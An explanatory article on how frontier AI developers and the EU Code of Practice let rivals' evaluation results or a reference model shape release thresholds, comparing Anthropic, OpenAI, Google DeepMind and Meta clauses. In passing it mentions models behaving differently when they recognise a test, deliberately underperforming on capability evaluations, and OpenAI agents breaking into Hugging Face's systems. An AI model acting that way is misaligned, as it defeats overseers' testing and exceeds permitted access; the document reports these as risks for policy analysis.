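# Using other developers' evaluation results as release thresholds for frontier AI models

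## What is a release threshold set by another developer's result?

A release threshold is a test result or finding that decides whether a developer may release an AI model, or with which safeguards. Developers set such thresholds for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A threshold usually depends only on the model being tested, such as whether it can help a novice make a known pathogen. A threshold that depends on the results or safeguards of other developers' models is a peer threshold. For example, a developer may argue that a strict standard protects nobody once a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. A rival may also show that a much safer model is feasible, which makes it harder to defend releasing a less safe one.

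### From a test to a decision

Most release thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. Examples include the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework, and nine of those frameworks include conditions for halting a deployment. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

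The tests are called evaluations, and they measure different things. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software. Testers try to bring out the most the model can do by using better prompts, more attempts and better tools, which is called elicitation. The software around the model in a test (its tools, memory, prompts and limits) is called the harness, and a poor one can make a capable model look harmless.

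In a safeguard evaluation, testers attack a developer's safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed. These safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, access limits, and usage monitoring. The result is much less informative for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

Other evaluations test whether a model tends to deceive, sabotage work or exceed its instructions when nobody has asked it to. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A clean result is then weak evidence of how it will behave in use. It might also underperform on capability tests, and for that case OpenAI prescribes either elicitation that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

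The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds applied in sequence. The first is a capability threshold, the level at which a model could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection. A developer may still release a model that crosses it, but must judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a model also needed a safety review to advance from each stage to the next (research, internal use, public release), and that the company was holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there had not been enough time to meet the company's standards.

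The judgement about remaining risk is much less firm than the capability result, and a developer has to choose what to compare its model with mainly when making that judgement.

### One model under three thresholds

In an invented example, testers send a model called Heron 1,000 disguised requests for help with a biological weapon. It gives usable help on 40 of them, a failure rate of 4%.

Suppose the developer decided a year ago not to release any model with a failure rate above 5%. Heron passes. This is an absolute threshold because the developer set it without reference to any other model. Older industries express absolute limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above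 one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers can't yet estimate risk that well. Most of them use capability thresholds instead because, as *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) explains, capabilities are easier to measure than risks and track harm more closely than the amount of computing power used in training.

In a real case from September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity after evaluations showed that, suitably equipped, it could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each step. Stronger safeguards were required as a result. The definition of the level does not depend on any other developer's score.

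A fixed pass mark on a public benchmark is also an absolute threshold, even if competitors publish scores on the same benchmark and the developer based the mark on their past scores. A threshold is a peer threshold only if a new result from a rival would change it.

Now suppose the developer's previous model failed 3% of the time, and the rule is that a new model may be no worse than the last one. This is a predecessor threshold, and Heron misses it because it fails 4% of the time. A predecessor threshold is practical because the developer has both models and can run the same test on each under the same conditions.

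For a peer threshold the developer looks outside. Say three rivals have models on the market with failure rates of 2%, 5% and 9%. Those three models are the comparison set, the models whose results set the threshold. The developer then needs some way to boil three numbers down to one, and perhaps an allowance on top. In general form the rule is: release only if

f ≤ S(r₁, …, rₙ) + m

where f is the new model's failure rate, r₁ to rₙ are the failure rates of the n models in the comparison set, S is the chosen summary of them (the best, the median or the worst), and m is the margin. Statisticians call m a non-inferiority margin: the largest shortfall against a comparator that still counts as "no worse".

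| Threshold | Figure it rests on | Heron (4%), no margin | Heron (4%), margin of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5%, fixed in advance | release | not applicable |
| Predecessor | 3%, the developer's last model | hold | release |
| Peer, best rival | 2% | hold | hold |
| Peer, median rival | 5% | release | release |
| Peer, worst rival | 9% | release | release |

Heron is the same model in every row, so whoever picks the row has more or less picked the outcome.

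The choice of summary also determines how the threshold changes as more models are added to the comparison set. If the best rate changes, it can only fall, and if the worst rate changes, it can only rise, while the median can move in either direction. A developer that measures itself against the worst peer therefore gets a looser standard whenever someone releases a model with a higher failure rate than the current worst. If it measures itself against the best peer, a model that refuses everything, including legitimate biology questions, would have a failure rate of zero and set a threshold that no useful model is likely to reach.

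The threshold must still specify which models belong in the set, whether open-weight models count, and whether one model is enough. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer compare a new model with a single accepted "safe reference model". The margin could be a fixed number of percentage points or a proportion of the rivals' rate. One percentage point is half of a 2% rate but only a ninth of a 9% rate. The rivals' figures may come from a different test harness, from testers who tried less hard, or from the rivals' own marketing. The threshold also needs a comparison date, because a rival may patch its model the week after Heron's test.

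Sampling noise could also change several of the verdicts in the table if the evaluation were rerun. An observed rate of 4% over 1,000 attempts has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%. That range includes both the predecessor's 3% and the median rival's 5%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in those two figures.

### What a rival's result can be used for

Under the formula, the peers' figure is the only test. In practice, a developer is more likely to have an absolute threshold already and to let peers' results affect it, which they can do in quite different ways.

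One use of another developer's result is to relax a requirement. If Heron's developer has a 5% limit and a rival model with equally dangerous capabilities is on the market with a result of 9%, the developer may argue for a limit nearer to 9%. Formally, the threshold becomes the looser of the two figures. The Frontier Model Forum describes a clause of this type in OpenAI's framework, which requires, among other conditions, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

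A peer result can also serve as a minimum standard. The threshold is then the stricter of the existing limit and the peer result. If the limit is 5% and the best rival is at 2%, Heron has to get down to 2%, so it fails where it would have passed comfortably under the 5% limit alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar commitment, but only for certain highly capable models and only where competitors have strong safety measures.

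The mildest use of another developer's result is to trigger further testing without changing the release threshold. Suppose Heron's testers found that it could not plan a certain kind of cyberattack, and a rival then reports that a model of similar size and training can. Heron may be weaker, or its testers may have used a worse harness. The sensible response is to test Heron again before relying on the earlier result, even if the rival's figure is too unreliable to justify changing a threshold.

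Which of these uses makes sense depends on what the rival's score measures. Suppose a rival's model scored 90 on a test and Heron scored 80. If the test counts dangerous hacking tasks completed, the rival's model is more dangerous, and its score is a possible reason to loosen Heron's limit, because the rival's model might already do for attackers whatever Heron could. If the test counts attacks that the safeguards blocked, the rival's model is safer, and its score is a reason to hold Heron back until it improves. A capability score alone isn't enough to support a looser limit, because a model that scores 90 with its safeguards off gives attackers very little if it is deployed behind strong safeguards. Heron's developer would also need a safeguard result showing that the rival released that capability without comparable protection.

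### Marginal risk

The relaxing use relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists because of other available models and tools. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack was 1% before there were frontier models, is 3% with the models now on the market, and would be 3.2% with Heron added. Heron adds 0.2 percentage points to today's risk, but it would also be part of a group of models that together add 2.2 points to the risk that existed before frontier models. Both figures are correct, but they could lead to different decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends considering marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, such as cyberattacks, but notes that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose. Ziosi and colleagues find developers using human performance,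 earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models as baselines. They also note a precedent in European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

A marginal comparison is a peer threshold only when the baseline includes rivals' models. OpenAI defines its "High" biological capability threshold by the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. This measure is marginal, but its baseline stays fixed as competitors release new models, so it works as an absolute threshold. Updating the baseline to the present is contentious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges some value in comparing a new model with other available models instead of with the web, but in the same passage calls it a slippery slope to base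 decisions about open-weight releases on comparisons with earlier ones.

### From 2023 to 2026

The commitments in the earliest frameworks were absolute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's September 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI's first framework followed in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI governance documents, it limited development and deployment based on a model's level of risk.

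Clauses about other developers became prominent in 2025. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the change as a response to shifts at the frontier, such as a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by comparison with competitors, and scored the framework lower for that.

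Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, from July 2026, explains that the old policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did, and that this could backfire because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This slightly overstates the change, because the Frontier Model Forum describes a provision in an earlier Anthropic policy for reconsidering required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. That provision already allowed the standard to be relaxed, and the new text adds conditions under which rivals' safety practices raise it. OpenAI's clause may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting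 its framework.

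## What do company frameworks say about rivals' models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written down how they would respond if another developer's model changed the situation. OpenAI sets a requirement and lists when a rival's conduct would let it relax that requirement. Anthropic no longer promises to meet a fixed standard for its most advanced future models, so most of its clauses about rivals instead commit it to do more when they are far behind or careful. Google DeepMind and Meta have considered other models when defining or judging risk.

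### Anthropic's three scenarios

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but it won't commit to following the recommendations alone. For some risks, the plans and recommendations are similar. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, the company plans to keep or improve its existing protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. This is close to a predecessor threshold for safeguards, and weaker safeguards at a rival company don't lower it.

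The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is much larger for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights (the parameters that make it work). The developer should be able to argue the same about malicious employees with full access. Anthropic's own plan lists work the company will do, such as security research and logging all critical development activity, but doesn't guarantee how safe the result will be.

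Appendix A of the policy connects the plan to the recommendations. It describes three scenarios in which competitors' positions commit Anthropic to more than its plan alone would.

In the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, the company has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then have a strong argument, along the lines of the industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor can end it by catching up in capability, regardless of the competitor's safeguards.

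The scenario called "competitors have strong safety measures" applies when competitors have such models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay developing and deploying its own highly capable models until they match or exceed the competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as its best efforts can establish what that is. This peer threshold can hold back a release, but only if every competitor at this level meets the condition. If three are careful and a fourth is careless, Anthropic has no obligation under this scenario, even though it could still copy the careful three.

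"General upleveling" is the only scenario that also covers less advanced models. A single competitor can trigger it if Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor's protection reduces an important risk significantly better than its own equivalent. Anthropic must also be able to introduce the protection with no more effort or expense than the competitor. Suppose a rival deploys an inexpensive classifier that lets through 1% of disguised weapons requests, and Anthropic's lets through 4%. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match the 1%, but it could keep releasing models in the meantime because this scenario doesn't necessarily require delays.

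The two scenarios that can delay a release do not cover the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which at least one competitor has a highly capable model and weak protections. They also do not cover cases where Anthropic cannot tell whether a competitor does. Both apply only when Anthropic has positive evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it will often not have enough information.

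Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported at the end of November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the postponement as a proactive step and not a response to an incident. Outsiders can't rely on this freedom to pause as they could on a commitment, though, because Anthropic can also decide not to use it.

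### What counts as "highly capable"

The two scenarios that can delay a release apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

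For the second route, Anthropic looks for progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with compound growth. If an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale has to grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. This test is demanding, and a model can be dangerous in other ways long before it passes. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but couldn't automate research,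 would fall outside both scenarios that can delay a release.

Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing down.

This distinction soon mattered for findings that METR, a non-profit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, published in November 2026. The Straits Times reported that METR had found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. By the newspaper's description, METR compared progress with AI help to progress without it. To count as the doubling in Anthropic's policy, the overall pace of progress must also have doubled relative to its past pace.

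It is uncertain whether Anthropic has declared its automated research threshold crossed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the automated research threshold, the commitments on highly capable models could now apply, but a second-hand report is weak evidence for such a specific claim.

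### When Anthropic argues from marginal risk

If a competitor is careless, Anthropic has a procedure for explaining and approving its decision, but it does not commit to delay. The procedure is part of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower once one accounts for the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

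The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably", which implies that the other developers' risk is part of the background. That is reasonable for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is less clearly right for a rival's hosted model, because its developer could still withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards.

A Risk Report must always cover absolute risk. For each type of threat, Anthropic assesses what risk remains after its protections and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. For example, the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight is framed as a comparison with another developer's model.

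Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It can still release such a model.

Further duties apply when two things are true together: Anthropic has determined that systems like its own are imposing a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and it is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by a marginal argument. The Risk Report must then also cover:

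- what the company knows about how its current and future models, and its protections, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing capabilities further;
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

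This is probably the most substantial check in the competitor clauses, because management can't make the decision alone. The company must make the extra disclosures when it relies "partly" on a marginal argument, but it needs the extra approval only when that argument plays a major role. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major.

The policy also doesn't make clear whether the special approval has to come before a model's release or could come with the next Risk Report, after users already have the model. The Board and the Trust approve a Risk Report, and Anthropic doesn't publish one with every release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy requires the competitor comparison and the special approval only for the full report.

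Outside review doesn't fully close this gap. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers highly capable models and omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly. The Board and the Trust could therefore approve a marginal argument before any outsider has responded to it. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the review first, and may later require this.

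### What the older policy allowed

An earlier provision, in version 2.1 of the policy (March 2025), let Anthropic lower the safeguards it required of itself if a developer without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

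Version 3.4 keeps both promises in some form, as duties to acknowledge absolute risk and to report on advocacy. The newer procedure is more thorough because it includes a comparison with competitors and approval by the Board and the Trust.

But the older policy also set required safeguards for each capability threshold, so relaxing them would have visibly departed from a published rule. Anthropic has since decided that fixed lists of controls for future capabilities are too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Under the current policy, outsiders should be able to see when the company has relied on a marginal argument, but they will find it harder to tell how much weaker its safeguards are as a result.

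When the rewritten policy appeared, the research organisation GovAI concluded in its analysis of the change, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also fears that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

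The honesty argument is a good reason to withdraw a promise that the company expected to break, but it doesn't justify the wording of the replacement. Anthropic could have been just as candid about competition while committing to match the most careful competitor, instead of acting only when every competitor is careful. The point about self-reporting applies especially to the competitor clauses, because the company that wants to release a model also assesses how safe its rivals are.

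### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards

OpenAI's marginal risk clause of April 2025 permits adjustment after a rival lowers the standard, and contains no matching duty to improve after a rival raises it. The situation it covers is one in which another frontier developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires special safeguards, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires, subject to four conditions:

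1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

The adjustment applies only to the capability area in question. If a rival releases a dangerous hacking model with poor protections, OpenAI cannot cite that release under this clause as a reason to relax its biological safeguards.

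The fourth condition only stops a developer from becoming as careless as its rival. In the Heron example, the limit is 5% and an equally dangerous rival has a failure rate of 9%. If the failure rate were the only measure of protection, the condition would allow any new limit below 9%, even 8.9%.

Most of the protection therefore depends on the second condition. Suppose the rival's model has 10,000 users and Heron would have 100 million. Heron could be slightly better protected per request and still add a great deal of risk, because many more people could use it to attempt an attack. A serious assessment of overall risk should account for this and rule out the adjustment. But OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, and the clause doesn't require an outside body to check the assessment.

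OpenAI's own summary of the clause differs from the framework in two respects. When announcing the new version, OpenAI said the clause is triggered when a rival "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework, developing one is enough. This broader trigger is harder to justify on grounds of marginal risk because an unreleased model gives the public no new means of attack, although someone might steal it or its developer might lose control of it. The summary also omits OpenAI's promise to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger. When the framework appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism that centred on the summary's wording.

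OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other developers' deployments. To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds, along with any public evidence about their safeguards.

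OpenAI attaches the four conditions to adjustments and doesn't repeat them for this routine step. If the group finds safeguards sufficient partly because rivals' models have already raised the baseline, this might have much the same effect as relaxing a requirement, but the framework leaves open whether it counts as an adjustment that the company must announce. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the comparison, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

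### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

OpenAI's safety rules have been changing since a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would develop its Preparedness Framework further to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement does not withdraw or reword the clause about rivals.

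In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to make a further update before any of its models reached Critical capability. When it placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, it was still linking to the April 2025 announcement as its Preparedness Framework. By November it had added processes around the framework. OpenAI now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The April 2025 wording remains the best guide to what OpenAI has promised about rivals, but its own models must now pass reviews introduced since then.

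OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, may limit how far the company could use the clause. It sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added measures reduce the risk enough. The provisions on accepting risk and on safety measures contain no exception for cases where a rival has weaker safeguards.

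The legal framework also applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a threshold far below what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe. OpenAI might therefore meet all four conditions for relaxing a safeguard and still need that safeguard to comply with its legal framework.

That protection depends on how the company decides what is acceptable. OpenAI lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments, so competitors' models could still influence its judgement even without a clause that mentions them. The EU's test for comparing a new model with a reference model works quite differently from either of OpenAI's frameworks.

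### Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company may consider, among other factors, the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Including both makes sense because, unless another model's mitigations are poor, its capabilities don't support the argument that a new release would add little risk.

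In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google also recommended some mitigations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protections. Anthropic later drew a similar distinction between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, included the comparison in its definition of the highest risk level. A model reached that level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. If people could already carry out the scenario with another company's model, Meta's model would arguably no longer enable it uniquely. A rival's release could therefore move Meta's model out of the highest risk level without any change to the model.

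OpenAI uses a similar idea without referring to rivals' models. It credits Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and resources without access to frontier AI. Like the company's 2021 baseline for biological capability, this baseline doesn't change when competitors release new models. The word "uniquely" doesn't fix the baseline unless the developer also specifies which tools and which date it means.

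### How precise the clauses are

Anthropic refers to "competitors", "relevant competitors" and "other relevant AI developers" without defining or listing them. For the scenario about strong safety measures, it narrows the group to developers that have a highly capable model or soon will. However, those developers may not have announced such a model, and "soon" could mean a month or a year.

A broader definition of rivals loosens both companies' commitments. The more developers Anthropic counts as competitors, the harder it is to show that none of them will soon have a highly capable model, or that all those who have one are careful, so Anthropic has fewer obligations to delay. OpenAI can relax if even one "frontier AI developer" has weak safeguards, so counting more developers gives it more opportunities. If two rivals qualify, the clause doesn't require OpenAI to compare itself with the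 safer one.

Anthropic's standards of proof are "clear evidence" and "strong evidence", and OpenAI's is rigorous confirmation. Neither company describes what would meet these standards, such as independent tests, published results or access to the rival's model. A high standard has different effects at the two companies, because OpenAI needs proof before it can relax a safeguard and Anthropic needs proof before it must delay a release. When the facts are unclear, OpenAI's stricter rule therefore stays in place, while Anthropic has no obligation to delay.

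In Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, a comparison with rivals can help to justify going ahead, but Anthropic sets no standard of proof for that comparison. It only has to report what it knows. A more cautious design would require stronger proof when a rival's conduct makes a release easier than when it makes one harder.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework specifies a benchmark for comparing safeguards or a numerical margin. Anthropic's commitment to "meet or exceed" its competitors amounts to a margin of zero, but it applies to an "overall" posture that combines security against theft, resistance to misuse and the model's own behaviour. If one competitor had the best security and another the best classifiers, Anthropic could reasonably claim to match both overall with weaker security than the first and weaker classifiers than the second. OpenAI's phrase "more protective" requires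 some advantage over the rival, but doesn't specify how much or on which test.

OpenAI also doesn't specify when it would measure the rival's safeguards, or what would happen if the rival improved them a month later. OpenAI's safeguards would have to stay more protective than the rival's, so it might have to tighten them again, but the clause includes no schedule for checking. Anthropic, by contrast, has to revisit the subject every few months for as long as its Risk Reports rely on a marginal argument.

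Some of this vagueness is defensible, mainly where it concerns benchmarks and margins. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a benchmark written into a policy in 2025 might well be useless by now. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. But a company could still name the competitors it is watching, give a date for each comparison and state who decides that the evidence is strong enough, since none of these details would go out of date quickly.

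The table sets out the Anthropic and OpenAI procedures.

| Clause | Direction | What the company compares | Proof required | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | Stricter; can delay a release | Whether rivals have or will soon have a highly capable model | Clear evidence that none will soon | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing specific to this scenario |
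| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Stricter; can delay a release | Overall risk reduction | Strong evidence about all rivals at this level | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing specific to this scenario |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | Stricter; need not delay a release | One rival's protection against Anthropic's equivalent, and its cost | Strong evidence about one rival | Not specified | Nothing specific to this scenario |
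| Anthropic: marginal risk analysis | Can help justify going ahead | Capabilities and protections, current and future | None specified | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust as well, if it plays a major role | The comparison, its role in the decision, the benefits and the advocacy, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI: adjustment after a rival's move | Looser, but still stricter than the rival | Safeguards in the same capability area | Rigorous confirmation | Leadership, normally on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The fact of the adjustment; it also shares information to support its claim to be more protective |
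| OpenAI: baseline risk in ordinary reviews | Not specified | Rivals' models past the same threshold, and their safeguards | Review of deployments and public evidence | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Its reasoning for major deployments, possibly redacted |

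## How does the EU's comparison with a reference model work?

The European Union's comparison is more formal than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that shows a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model" may skip some of the outside testing and reporting the Code otherwise requires. The developer still has to decide, on other grounds, whether the new model is safe enough to release.

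According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It came out on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the comparison with a reference model. Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

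The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has such capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or powerful decision-makers.

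For each risk, the signatory works out how harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The comparison with a reference model is also made separately for each risk, so a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" for biological weapons but not for hacking.

### Choosing the reference model

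A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, must also have received a report on the model.

A model from before July 2025 therefore needs no assessment under the Code to serve as a reference. The European Commission gives these models until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, so for now a developer could compare a new model with one that has never met the Act's requirements. This probably makes little difference for frontier models. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting that lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models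 at the time. A frontier model from late 2026 would almost certainly outscore all three and so fail the comparison, but a small, cheap model might not.

The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (such as the tools it can use), safeguards and relevant architecture. The Code presumes this visibility if the developer built the model itself or has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the model's parameters.

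Finally, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. An old model that attackers have been using successfully would therefore not qualify, whatever its release date.

A rival's closed model falls outside both presumptions. The Code doesn't rule out using one as the reference model, but the developer would have to argue that it knows enough about the model without having the parameters, and allow for whatever it doesn't know.

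Open-weight models are easier to use because their parameters are available, but a full assessment may also need details of the training data, which their developers may not have published. An open-weight model released since July 2025 must also have completed the Code's own assessment. This is a problem for recent models from Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not among the signatories. A developer will therefore mostly compare a new model with its own earlier or larger models, and occasionally with a well-documented open-weight one.

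### What the new model has to show

First, the new model must not introduce a materially different risk scenario, meaning a new way for the harm in question to occur. If the reference model could only answer questions about growing a pathogen, for example, a new model that can operate laboratory equipment introduces a different scenario, even if both models have the same biological knowledge.

Next come the benchmark scores. These are capability tests in dangerous subjects, so a lower score is safer. The new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". If b is a model's score on a given benchmark and ε is the permitted error, the condition is

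b(new) ≤ b(reference) + ε for every benchmark.

One clearly higher score can make a model fail the comparison, even if its average is low. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability only if it results in no material increase in risk. The benchmarks may be "light-weight", but the developer still has to run them to the Code's usual standard, with elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage.

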